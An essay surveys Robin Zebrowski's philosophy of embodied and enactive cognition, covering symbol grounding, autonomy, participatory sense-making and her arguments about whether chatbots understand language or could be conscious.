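# Robin Zebrowski on embodiment and whether language models understand

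## Bodies, robots and meaning: the background and Zebrowski's work to 2020

Robin Zebrowski is a cognitive scientist and philosopher at Beloit College in Wisconsin who has worked since the 1990s on whether a machine could have a mind. Her field is 4E cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on a creature's body and surroundings as well as on computation in its head. She is sceptical of chatbots on these grounds, and argues that they produce language but do something very different with it than people do. She still grants that machines are already intelligent, and she writes more often about minds, consciousness and social life than about "understanding".

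Chatbots run on language models. To make a language model, developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into words and parts of words, and have a program predict each piece from the pieces before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's numbers, often billions of them, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A trained model will rate "touch" as a likely continuation of "the kettle is too hot to", though it has never touched anything. Further training, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, turns the model into a chatbot. Many current models also learn from images and sound, but text remains central. Whether "hot" means anything to such a system is a new version of a problem cognitive scientists were already arguing over when Zebrowski was a student.

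### The mind as computation over symbols

Zebrowski studied psychology and philosophy at Rutgers University in the mid-1990s. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Embracing the Mad Science of Machine Consciousness* (2024), she recalls that the two departments seemed to blend into one around the Center for Cognitive Science, where AI served as an applied test of theories of mind. Researchers would learn what minds are if they built one somewhat like ours, and failure would suggest that minds might not be computational systems or that the researchers had used the wrong materials or structures. She still has her papers from a 1996 seminar called "What is Cognitive Science". They include a passage by Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading defender of the computational view, warning that a mature science of mind might have to give up categories such as "voluntary" and "conscious". A few years later she wrote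 a master's thesis, which she now calls "almost certainly naïve", on chatbots and their place beside biological intelligences in the story of evolution.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the computational view its best-known form in 1976, when they claimed that a physical system that stores and manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligence requires. A symbol in this sense is a token that the system handles by its shape alone. A program can derive "the street gets wet" from "if it rains, the street gets wet" and "it rains" by matching patterns, and the derivation would work just as well if the programmer had typed X in place of "it rains". This explained how a machine could reason correctly without anyone interpreting the symbols, but it didn't explain what makes the symbol for rain stand for rain.

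Stevan Harnad named this gap in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, never to a thing in the world. Harnad allowed that someone who already speaks another language might crack the code, as scholars have deciphered dead languages. He thought that a learner with no first language could not, and that a purely symbolic computer was in the same position. His remedy was to connect a basic set of names to the senses and define other words in terms of them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will then recognise the first zebra they see.

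Applied to language models, this becomes the grounding argument that words mean nothing to a system without sensorimotor experience (what a creature learns by perceiving and moving its body), and that a model trained on text has none. The comparison with the dictionary is imperfect because a large body of text also records which events follow which and how people use words in thousands of situations. How much a model can recover from these patterns is a question for experiment. Harnad also concedes in his zebra example that only some words have to be learned through experience.

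### Concepts from perception and action

Harnad kept the symbols and connected them to the senses. Embodied theories of cognition go further and hold that concepts themselves are built from perception and action. "Embodied" is the first E of 4E cognition. "Embedded" adds that thinkers rely on their surroundings, and "extended" that a notebook or a prosthesis can be part of the thinking. On the "enactive" view, cognition emerges from the interaction between an autonomous agent and its world. The 4E label covers much disagreement, and *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes four varieties of enactivism alone. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, embodied theories all hold that embodiment is necessary for cognition, where embodiment means the way an organism's sensorimotor capacities let it deal successfully with its surroundings.

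The claim that embodiment is necessary for understanding is a strong one, and the case for it begins with concrete concepts. On the embodied account, a person who thinks of kicking a ball partly reuses the brain processes that control kicking. Olaf Hauk and colleagues found support for this in 2004, when they scanned people who were silently reading verbs. Words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas of the motor system next to or overlapping those that the same people used to move the tongue, fingers and feet. The finding is suggestive, but the motor activity might be a result of understanding the word rather than part of it.

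Abstract concepts need a further step, because nobody can perceive or handle something like inflation. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980, according to Beloit College's *Mark Johnson*), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that people think about such things by borrowing from bodily experience. They developed the idea into a general programme in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). Johnson's summary in the University of Oregon's *Mark Johnson* describes the second book as being about how philosophy changes once philosophers take seriously the ties between bodily experience and meaning, concepts, thought and language.

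One of Lakoff and Johnson's examples is the metaphor "more is up". People say that prices rise, temperatures fall and turnout hits a low, although a price has no height. Lakoff and Johnson trace this habit to early experience. A child who fills a glass or piles up blocks repeatedly sees the level rise as the amount grows, and comes to associate the two. Later the child can use height to think about quantities that nobody can see. The metaphor also lets people draw inferences. Things that climb can level off or crash, so someone who hears for the first time that rents have "hit the ceiling" can still understand that they have stopped rising. The experience of up and down depends on having a body that stands, falls and lifts things against gravity. On this account, a system that had only read about rising prices would have the language of the metaphor without the physical experience it comes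 from.

That conclusion needs one more premise, that a concept must be acquired the way humans acquire it to count as a concept. Lakoff and Johnson's theory, if it is right, explains only where human abstract concepts come from. Text also pairs "rise" with "more" in descriptions of bathtubs and rents, and a system could learn from it to draw every inference in the last paragraph. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether the extra premise is true.

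Zebrowski took the embodied side early. In her 2008 article *Continuous Sticktogetherations and Somethingelsifications*, she described a "second generation" of cognitive science that was overturning the tradition of Noam Chomsky, Newell and Simon. The abstract on the philosophy index PhilPeople lists Lakoff, Johnson and the philosopher Andy Clark as examples of this second generation. She saw them as continuing the old project while taking evolution into account, and traced their approach back to the American pragmatists. Beloit College still lists conceptual metaphor, gesture and their implications for machine minds among her research interests.

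### Merleau-Ponty and Brooks's robots

Her 2010 paper *In Dialogue With the World* looks for support in robotics, pairing the roboticist Rodney Brooks with Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the mid-twentieth-century French philosopher who put the body at the centre of his account of perception. Merleau-Ponty gave great weight to the case of Schneider, a brain-injured veteran who could blow his nose or scratch a mosquito bite but could not draw a circle in the air on request. If every movement began with an inner description of its goal, scratching should have been no easier for him than drawing the circle. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body has its own practical grasp of a situation, which he called habit, in the sense of skill. In his view, when the body acquires such a habit, it already grasps a meaning.

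Brooks reached a similar view through engineering. Earlier robots took in sensor data, built an internal model of the room, computed a plan from it and only then moved. They were slow, and they failed when somebody moved a chair. From the mid-1980s, Brooks and his students at MIT instead built robots from many simple control loops that ran all the time, each connecting sensors directly to motors.

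One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's offices. One loop steered it away from obstacles. Another used a laser to find a can and turned the body until the arm faced it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own loop monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. Sensors on the hand guided it down to the can, and the fingers closed when something broke a light beam between them. Herbert had no map of the office and no stored statement that a can stood on the desk. Its loops were coordinated through the position of its body and the can in the beam, rather than through a central model.

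Zebrowski calls the parallel between the two men "strict and remarkable", and she thinks the robots confirm Merleau-Ponty's ideas. She considers the picture of minds as isolated entities that shuffle symbols without interacting "simply absurd". In her view, dialogue with the world and with other people comes first.

Others had connected Merleau-Ponty with robotics before Zebrowski. In *Phenomenology and Situated Action* (1996), Loren and Dietrich proposed that he could supply the theory that the new robotics lacked, because he drew so heavily on biology and psychology. (Eric Dietrich later wrote with Zebrowski.) Zebrowski instead used the robots as evidence for the philosophy, which is harder to establish. Herbert could do a useful job in a messy office without a central model, but everything it needed was in front of its sensors, which isn't true for a person planning next month's journey.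 Merleau-Ponty was also describing a lived body, one that somebody experiences from within. Lemmen (1996) drew on him, on Brooks and on the pragmatist John Dewey, and still insisted that the living body is not a machine.

The robots discredit one argument for the older view, that nothing could act sensibly without a central model, but "confirms" is still too strong. Herbert used no language, so it cannot show how much of language depends on having a body. In *Robin Zebrowski*, an interview with the site Uses This, Zebrowski said that she taught theories of embodiment with LEGO robots.

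### Humanoid bodies

If human concepts come from human bodies, a machine may need a body like ours to share them. Several advocates of embodied AI have drawn that conclusion. Alan Turing considered a similar idea in 1950, when he suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and then teaching it English.

In *Fear of a Bot Planet*, Zebrowski (2020) discussed humanoid embodiment together with anthropomorphism and machine consciousness. These subjects belong together because a humanoid body might give a machine something closer to human experience, but it also makes people see a mind whether or not there is one. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, retell how Cog, a humanoid robot from Brooks's laboratory, had this second effect on Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology. Turkle knew what Cog could and could not do, yet she was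 pleased when its head turned to follow her, and she caught herself competing with another visitor for its attention, so reactions like hers are poor evidence about what goes on in a robot.

Zebrowski also doesn't think that a humanoid body would be enough. She and McGraw remark that "I love you" means something very different coming from a person than from Pepper, a commercial robot with a head, arms, cameras and touch sensors. A defender of the grounding argument therefore has to explain what a human body has that Pepper's lacks.

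### Which body does meaning require?

Zebrowski's own earlier work makes that harder. In *Altering the Body* (2006) she examined bioethicists, mostly people working in policy, who objected to changing human bodies through biotechnology. She argued that their ideas of human nature were vague and contradictory, and assumed a standard body that all humans share. In her interview with Uses This, she described a dream laboratory with equipment that fits this argument, including a belt that signals north by vibrating against the waist and a device that turns camera images into patterns of stimulation on the tongue. In a 2020 book chapter she again wrote of bodies in the plural, citing the "many various ways real bodies appear in the real world", and held that they structure thought and language. But if there is no standard body, meaning can't require a standard set of senses and limbs.

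John Locke told of a blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that a person without sight can learn the word but miss the idea. Later research suggests that blind people can understand more about sight and colour than Locke's story implies. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, in *Language and Experience* (1985), followed a girl called Kelli who had been blind from birth or soon after. When an adult told her to "look up", she reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. By about the age of five, she had also worked out that physical things have colours and ideas do not.

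In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. The two groups answered questions that required reasoning about colour in much the same way. Both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, would probably be the same colour and that two cars might well not be. They applied the same pattern to invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they have. The blind participants had learned the general principles of object colour through language more reliably than the colours of particular objects.

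These results refute a strict grounding argument, on which each concept needs its own sense. Blind people may lack the experience of red, and someone who counts that experience as part of the meaning will say that they miss something. But they still reason and converse about colour, and it would be absurd to say that the word means nothing when they use it. Harnad's weaker version fits the results better, because people born blind have touch, hearing, warmth, movement and other people, and can connect colour words to all of these, much as the learner connects "zebra" to horses and stripes. The results therefore don't justify assuming that meaning would carry on as before without the remaining senses.

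These cases do make it harder to argue that a chatbot lacks the right body. Sight cannot be essential, and neither can hearing, since deaf people have full languages of their own. Helen Keller lost both before she was two and learned English through her hand. Touch is harder to rule out, but Pepper has touch sensors, and Zebrowski does not think they give its words a human meaning. Keller and Kelli also had living bodies that had to keep themselves going, which no sensor provides. Enactivists call this kind of self-maintenance autonomy, and from 2021 Zebrowski's argument depends on it more than on any particular sense or limb.

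## Meaning made between living participants: the papers of 2021 and 2022

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it does its work without supervision. Philosophers who call a person autonomous usually mean that the person can set and pursue their own goals, or even has free will. Zebrowski and Eli McGraw, a recent Beloit graduate, separated these uses in *Autonomy and Openness in Human and Machine Systems* (2021). In the abstract on PhilPeople, they complain that research on AI and machine consciousness often ignores social cognition, or treats it as one more application of ordinary thinking. Their remedy starts from the enactive sense of autonomy, in which an autonomous system is precarious and lasts only as long as its processes keep producing and sustaining one another.

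A bacterium is a simple example. It takes in sugar to power chemical reactions, and some of these rebuild the membrane that holds the reactions together. Without sugar, the bacterium eventually breaks down. A car needs fuel to run, but it stays intact when the tank is empty.

### From needs to shared meaning

A bacterium has needs because it can fail to maintain itself, so parts of its surroundings are good or bad for it. When it swims towards sugar, it treats the sugar as good. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as the most basic kind of meaning. Humans have social needs too. As Zebrowski and McGraw put it in their 2022 paper, "I need food, and I also need a friend." A person has to maintain a body and a place among other people, and things can go badly for either.

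Other people are also sense-makers. According to traditional accounts, when two people meet, each privately works out what the other has in mind, either by inference or by imagining being in the other's position, and then acts. Zebrowski and McGraw think these accounts leave out what the encounter itself contributes. In their example, two people meet in a hallway and each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step to the same side. Both correct themselves and end up face to face again. Each wants only to keep walking, yet every attempt to end the blocking prolongs it. By the third sidestep, the encounter may have become awkward or funny, which neither of them intended.

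Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo named this participatory sense-making in 2007. On their account, a social interaction can become a self-sustaining pattern, and some of its meaning arises in that pattern and cannot be reduced to what each participant intended. The participants must also remain autonomous. If one person picked the other up and moved them, the social interaction in this sense would end.

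Conversation can work the same way. *Making sense together* (Kronsted, Henley and Giguere, 2026) describes a light-hearted chat that drifts into politics. The participants notice that the mood has changed, though possibly none of them steered the conversation that way.

Still, an unintended pattern is not enough for shared meaning, because the participants must also have something at stake. Two delivery robots with the same rule for avoiding obstacles could keep blocking each other in a hallway, but this wouldn't be awkward for either of them, because neither has anything at stake. An experiment like those Zebrowski and McGraw cite can therefore show that an interaction achieves more than its participants could alone without showing that the participants must be alive.

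### Two people on one crank

In *Haptically Linked Dyads* (2006), Reed, Peshkin and colleagues had 30 students stand in pairs at opposite ends of a two-handled crank, with a curtain between them. A projector displayed a target on a disk fixed to the crank. The students had to turn the crank, sometimes alone and sometimes together, until a mark lay inside the target. They were not allowed to speak.

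Working alone, the students took 680 milliseconds on average. Pairs were 54.5 milliseconds faster than the average of their two members, and 24.8 milliseconds faster than the quicker member. The researchers had doubled the crank's inertia for pairs, so they weren't faster simply because they shared the load. The students pushed about twice as hard together as alone, mostly against each other, and many felt that their partner was in the way. The force recordings showed that many pairs had divided the work without being told to, with one person doing more to start the crank and the other doing more to stop it.

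The same group then secretly replaced one partner with a motor. In Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2006), *Haptic cooperation between people, and between people and machines*, an accomplice stood at the other handle, and 10 of 11 students thought they were working with a person. The motor played back an amplified version of the student's own average push while the crank sped up, and left the braking to the student. The gain shrank to 5.8 milliseconds, and no student developed the division of labour that pairs of people had. The researchers suspected the playback failed because it did not adapt to the student.

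This is good evidence that two people can, by responding to each other, find a solution that neither has alone. But it doesn't show whether a motor that adapted would have worked as well as a person. Zebrowski and McGraw also write, incorrectly, that the students did not know whether they were working alone or in a pair, and use this to support the idea that participatory sense-making can occur between people who are unaware of each other. Reed and colleagues report that the students knew of each other's presence throughout, and some students complained about their partners.

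### Finding another person by touch

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, reduced the encounter to movement and touch. Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe the experiment in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with partners in separate rooms. Each participant used a mouse to move left and right along a line in a shared virtual space, and felt a tap on a finger of the free hand when they met an object.

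Participants could encounter three kinds of object, all of which felt the same: the partner, a stationary object, and a lure that copied the partner's movements exactly at a fixed distance. Only the partner could feel the contact in return. Participants clicked whenever they judged that they had met the other person.

| | Partner | Moving lure | Stationary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
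| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Zebrowski and McGraw take the experiment to show that people can consistently tell another person from both decoys. Participants did click on their partner more often than on either decoy, but they also touched the partner far more often than the moving lure. Per contact, they clicked on the lure at least as often as on the partner. So individual participants could tell something moving from something stationary, but they could not tell the person from the lure. Auvray and colleagues claim only that participants distinguished the person or the lure from the stationary object.

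People who felt a tap tended to turn back to find its source. When two participants met, both felt the tap and both turned back, so they met again and kept hovering around each other. The lure did not tend to stay nearby, because its movements depended on what the partner was feeling somewhere else. Most clicks landed on the partner because the participants stayed close while searching for each other.

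This corrected result fits participatory sense-making better than the one Zebrowski and McGraw report, since the pair succeeded at something neither member could do alone. It also invites an objection, which Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) set out in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*. Clicks at random moments would also have landed mostly on the partner, so perhaps the interaction kept two people in the same place without either recognising the other.

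Lenay and Stewart had tried to answer this by giving each object its own sound, and participants then usually identified their partner's sound correctly. But Froese and colleagues point out that participants could have done this by noticing which of the two moving objects' sounds came up more often. Froese and colleagues therefore removed the sounds and told 17 pairs to work as teams and help each other find one another. A contact with the partner was nearly twice as likely to produce a click as a contact with the lure (1.17% against 0.65%). Participants also reported a clearer sense of the other's presence in trials where both had clicked correctly than in trials where only one had. So people can recognise each other through such limited contact, at least when they cooperate.

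None of this requires the partner to be alive. Froese and colleagues cite computer simulations with artificial agents that support Auvray's result, and such an agent needs only a rule for turning back. The experiments are evidence for the theory's claim that interaction performs some of the cognitive work, but its requirement that participants be autonomous rests on the philosophical argument about needs.

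### Dogs, Aibo and sociomorphing

If participatory sense-making needs autonomous participants, it is unclear what to call the exchanges people already have with robots. The usual answer is anthropomorphism, in which people imagine human capacities in a machine that lacks them. In 2020, Johanna Seibt and two colleagues proposed another description, sociomorphing, in which a person perceives the social capacities an animal or machine actually has and adjusts to them, often without thinking about it. For example, people undress in front of a dog without shame, though they know the dog is there and may well talk to it.

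Zebrowski's dog steals things she has put out of its reach, then carries them into view so that someone will chase it. The angrier she gets, the more the dog runs. She wants the object back and the dog appears to want the chase, and each keeps the other going. Zebrowski and McGraw count this as a kind of participatory sense-making. They hesitate to credit the dog with a human sort of plan, and the concept of sociomorphing lets them call the game social without doing so.

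They apply the idea to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which changes its behaviour as its owners train it. When Aibos became impossible to repair, some Japanese families held funerals for them. One owner said getting an Aibo had been like having a new baby, because "we had to raise it". On an account based on anthropomorphism, the owners would have put the robot in the place of a dog or a child. Zebrowski and McGraw think the owners knew it was neither, and were responding to something new that really could learn from them. They prefer sociomorphing because it allows for degrees, and for interactions in which one side has far more social ability than the other.

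The difference is greatest with language. They say a robot's "I love you" differs from a person's because very different capacities produce the words. Someone who is sociomorphing can enjoy hearing a robot say it, and answer, without thinking that the robot loves anyone.

The concept of sociomorphing is less helpful when it is unclear what a machine can do. Sociomorphing by definition means perceiving features that are really there, so an owner who feels that Aibo is glad to see them is sociomorphing only if Aibo has something like gladness. The owner cannot tell from the feeling whether it does, and Zebrowski and McGraw accept that people might be unable to distinguish a machine's capacities from human ones by perception. Their vocabulary describes the relationship well once someone has found out what the machine can do.

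### Habits in place of metabolism

They write that Aibo "clearly lacks autonomy in the enactive sense", and that artificial systems have not yet achieved the kind of self-maintenance that enactivists mean. But they do not say that a machine could never be autonomous. In the same paper, they wonder whether degrees of autonomy are already emerging, and mention Boston Dynamics's dog-like robots as possible candidates.

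The way forward they find most convincing comes from Di Paolo. In 2003 he asked whether a robot would need metabolism for things to mean something to it, or whether it could instead acquire "a *way of life*", by which he meant habits. Like an organism, a habit keeps itself going through its own activity and can die out. Someone who walks every evening is more likely to walk the next evening, but rain or sore knees can weaken the habit, and a month in bed can end it for good. A robot with a network of habits that supported one another might therefore have something to lose, even without a metabolism.

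Researchers have begun to build such systems. Safron, Hipólito and Clark (2023), in *Bio A.I*, describe a robot controller by Woolford and Egbert that produces movements from the robot's own past movements. The controller strengthens movements that support the larger pattern of behaviour and weakens those that don't. The robot learned to tell objects apart without any outside measure of success. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a matching account of error, in which an action is wrong when it doesn't fit with the agent's other actions and goals. Their example is an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another.

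Whether a habit is really autonomous remains unsettled, and Di Paolo (2010) leaves the question open in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*. Zebrowski took up the idea again in a talk for a conference on John Dewey in October 2025, which Beloit College lists as "Machines of Action-Undergoing: Deweyan Habits for Enactive AI". The title echoes Dewey's view that experience combines acting on the world with undergoing the consequences.

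### The autonomy argument

The two papers contain the materials for a general argument about machines and meaning. The numbered version here is a reconstruction, because Zebrowski and McGraw do not set the argument out in steps. Their stated aim is to help researchers who want to build robots with general intelligence.

1. Something can mean anything to a system only if things can matter to that system, for better or worse.
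2. Things can matter to a system only if it has enactive autonomy, and so an existence of its own to maintain.
3. No artificial system so far has enactive autonomy.
4. Therefore nothing means anything to any artificial system so far.

Premise 1 is too strong if it requires every meaningful thing to matter. "Seventeen is a prime number" makes no difference to most people's lives, and they understand it anyway. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that some things matter to whoever understands the sentence. Even then, a philosopher who thinks understanding a word means using it correctly and drawing the right inferences will reject it. An enactivist can reply that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without meaning anything to the tree. But a tree does nothing with that information, whereas a language model uses what it learned from text to answer new questions. The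 comparison doesn't settle the matter, and I doubt any experiment on behaviour could.

Defenders of premise 2 have to explain why people care about things that do nothing for their survival, as when a hunger striker puts a cause above food. Zebrowski and McGraw can answer that people also maintain social identities, which may conflict with the needs of the body. But the wider the range of identities that count, the harder it is to exclude a machine's goals, such as a chess program's goal of reaching better positions. Enactivists answer that losing changes nothing for the program. That is a real difference between the program and a hungry animal, but calling it decisive already assumes much of the premise. Autonomy would also not be enough for things to mean something to a system. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if this stops, yet few people would say that a draught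 means something to it. Di Paolo accordingly treats autonomy as making sense-making possible, but sense-making also requires a system to regulate its interactions with its surroundings.

Premise 3 is the most secure for ordinary robots. A robot vacuum cleaner drives to its charger much as an animal seeks food, but if it doesn't get there, it sits undamaged until its owner plugs it in. Claims that software can maintain itself would challenge the premise, and so would Di Paolo's proposal. If self-maintaining habits are enough, Woolford and Egbert's robot may already be a counterexample, and its surroundings would then mean something to it, which is hard to believe of so simple a machine. Counting habits only in living creatures would avoid that result, but Di Paolo would then have no alternative to metabolism. Zebrowski and McGraw speak of gradations, which would allow an answer in between,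 but they don't say how much autonomy is enough.

### "The soup is too hot"

The autonomy argument is easy to confuse with the grounding argument, on which words mean nothing without sensorimotor experience. One sentence can separate them.

A model trained only on text can infer from "the soup is too hot" that someone might burn their tongue, and it can suggest waiting or adding cold milk. But it has never had any contact with heat, so both arguments count against the claim that it understands the sentence.

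Suppose a robot with a heat sensor dips a probe into the bowl, measures 85 degrees, compares this with a limit of 65 and announces that the soup is too hot. The word "hot" now has a connection to heat that does not run through other words, which may satisfy a defender of the grounding argument, at least about that word. But the soup is "too" hot for the person who is going to eat it, and an engineer chose 65 degrees with that person in mind. The robot won't eat the soup and can't be scalded by it. Even if the limit protected the probe from melting, a robot with a melted probe would just wait for a replacement. The autonomy argument applies to this robot as it did to the text-only model, and would still apply if the thermometer were more accurate.

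The soup can be too hot for a person whether or not they sense it, because it can damage their body. Someone whose mouth is numb after a visit to the dentist may feel nothing and still get burned.

A child may say the sentence to a parent to put off dinner, and the parent may take it as a request for help and blow on the spoon. If the child laughs and asks for more blowing, the complaint has become a game that neither of them planned. On Zebrowski and McGraw's account, they have made that meaning together. The robot could also blow on the spoon, and the child might enjoy it just as much, but for now only the child would be making sense of the game.

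## What Zebrowski has said about chatbots, 2022 to 2026

Zebrowski and McGraw wrote mainly about robots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public argument about machine minds moved to systems with no body. Zebrowski followed it with some exasperation, because people seemed to her to have forgotten decades of work on the same questions. Her fullest public answer is a January 2024 essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. In it she makes five claims about machines, and she supports some much better than others.

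### Intelligent already

Zebrowski writes that "no one doubts" machines are intelligent, and she thinks a calculator is far more mathematically intelligent than any living human. But she finds that kind of intelligence "profoundly dull" and is interested instead in how conscious experience arises from parts that aren't conscious.

Zebrowski objects partly to the vocabulary. People use "AI" for clever programs that solve one kind of problem, for attempts to copy human intelligence, and for artificial general intelligence, and none of these uses implies anything about consciousness. She would keep the label for the clever programs and call the study of artificial minds "machine consciousness". Her concession commits her to little, because if a calculator's unmatched skill at arithmetic is no sign of a mind, great skill at solving problems may not be one either.

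### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA in which it described feelings and a fear of being turned off. He said LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month.

Zebrowski's explanation is that researchers have separated cognition from consciousness so completely that they have no solid theory of how the two are connected. William James, one of the founders of American psychology, defined the subject as the study of states of consciousness. Cognitive scientists later learned to study memory and reasoning without asking whether anyone experiences them. Zebrowski compares these scientists to her dog, who gets as close as possible to a piece of chocolate and then pointedly looks away. She thinks that without a theory connecting cognition and consciousness, people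 end up making claims like Lemoine's, which have little to do with what the systems can do.

Lemoine partly agreed with her. He wrote on Twitter that no scientific framework existed for deciding whether the chatbot was sentient, and that his own opinion was based on his religious beliefs. The lack of a framework explains why he and his critics had no agreed way to settle the question, but not why he thought the chatbot was sentient.

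Zebrowski and four co-authors offer another diagnosis in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024). They take the controversy as a sign that some people still treat the Turing test as a test of sentience. In that test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Zebrowski and her co-authors doubt that Turing meant passing it to define even intelligence. On this account, Lemoine did have a theory, but a bad one, that anything that talks like a person also has feelings like a person.

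A survey makes the second diagnosis more plausible. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. They rated it below everything except robots for experience. They separated cognition from consciousness, just as Zebrowski says researchers do, and this led them away from Lemoine's conclusion.

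Knowing how a system works can have the same effect. The philosopher David Chalmers said in MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) that if he had come across LaMDA or ChatGPT in the 1990s, without knowing how they worked, he would have thought them quite likely to be conscious. He was more sceptical when he spoke to AI researchers in New Orleans, although he still had no agreed theory of consciousness to go on.

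### Language as something people do together

Zebrowski accepts that language models seem to use language, but she calls what they do "wildly different" from what people do. She doesn't argue for this in the essay and instead refers readers to *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Clare Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher, which extends participatory sense-making to language. The argument below therefore comes from other enactivists, in that book and in later work on language models.

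Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher start with acts that one person cannot complete alone. Holding out a cup, for example, becomes giving only when another person takes it, and the act can go wrong if that person thinks they are being asked to admire the cup. Over time a community settles on gestures and phrases, such as "here you are", that invite a particular response from anyone who knows them. In conversation people take turns making such moves, and the speaker adjusts as the listener nods or frowns.

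People also adopt each other's words. A child whose father says "careful" on the stairs may later say it to herself when he isn't there. In the book's terms, she is becoming a linguistic body, a person who gets her ways of speaking from others and has to make them her own. On this view, a sentence is an act within a relationship, and its meaning depends on what it does there.

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply this picture to language models in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that inflated claims about the models' linguistic abilities depend on two assumptions. One is that a language such as English is a distinct and complete thing, whose essential features a model could capture. They reply that language is a way of acting, and that speakers keep changing what counts as English by speaking it, so there is no finished object to model.

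The other assumption is that data can fully capture a language. A transcript of the child's game with the hot soup would include "it's too hot" and perhaps a note that she laughed. It would leave out most of the timing and facial expressions, and might not mention the blowing on the spoon that turned the complaint into a game. Birhane and McGann point out that Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948, deliberately set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

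Birhane and McGann then name three features of human language that they think models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness, which means that the speaker has something to lose. Their main illustration is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use to get past automatic moderation online. Users write "unalive" for "kill", for instance, because a platform may hide posts containing the ordinary word, and they need another word if moderators catch on. A model trained on the posts can learn what "unalive" means, but it never risked having a post of its own hidden. Birhane and McGann conclude that models in their present form cannot be linguistic agents in the way humans are.

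The assumption about data matters less than they suggest. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objects that he knows nobody who holds either assumption. A developer can also admit that text leaves out a lot and still think it contains enough.

Chatbots also take part in exchanges more than the word "data" implies. When a chatbot produces "Shall I shorten it?" and the user types "yes", the user treats the question as an offer and completes it, much as someone completes a gift by taking the cup. An enactivist can answer that only the user has a stake in whether the exchange goes well, but that is the autonomy argument again. Zebrowski's claim that the difference is "wild" therefore depends on that argument as well as on the book she cites.

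### The world of GPT-3

Dietrich and colleagues give a different reason for denying that language models deal in language. They borrow the biologist's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular organism experiences it, and apply it to machines in the looser sense of a task environment. They write that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, "knows nothing about proteins" and that its world consists of correlations between strings of bits. Likewise, they argue, the world of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, consists of correlations between words and phrases. They call it "simply a mistake" to think that GPT-3's knowledge of its world gives it insight into ours, as they say Chalmers suggested.

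For contrast, they describe a system by the AI researcher Luc Steels in which artificial agents develop a language among themselves. They write that its words mean something to the agents "at least in some sense". This view is much more generous to machines than Zebrowski's work with McGraw. Steels's agents have no more need to keep themselves going than GPT-3 does, so the autonomy argument would rule them out too.

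The argument from *Umwelt* also has a gap, because a system may know about more than what it receives. A brain receives only nerve impulses and chemical signals, but nobody concludes that people know only about those. People can act on things and see what happens, and GPT-3 could not. The difference is therefore one of sensorimotor experience, so this passage is closer to the grounding argument than to Zebrowski's enactive one. The passage has five authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of it is hers.

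### How far off is a conscious machine?

"We are nowhere near making conscious machines," Zebrowski writes in the essay, and she wants philosophers to repeat this "loudly and often". Her reason is that nobody is near a theory of consciousness good enough for an artificial version to make sense. For some years she stayed away from the main conference on consciousness, partly because it gave a platform to pseudoscience. She went back in 2023 and decided that the conference is weird because consciousness itself is weird.

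The lack of a theory is a good reason to think that nobody could build a conscious machine on purpose, but a weaker reason to think that nobody has built one by accident. Dietrich and colleagues note that people can build a fire without knowing any chemistry, but they deny that anyone could stumble on human-level intelligence in the same way, because it is too complex. But consciousness may not require human-level intelligence, since Zebrowski's dog is presumably conscious without it.

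Zebrowski is more cautious in the joint paper than in her essay. She and her co-authors reject any claim, made before there is evidence, that AI systems must be conscious or cannot be, preferring to acknowledge the moral risk that a system might be conscious, "either now or at some time in the future". Someone can hold both positions by treating present-day consciousness as very unlikely but not impossible, though "nowhere near" doesn't convey even that much doubt. Oddly, the essay omits the autonomy argument, which would give Zebrowski firmer grounds for her confidence.

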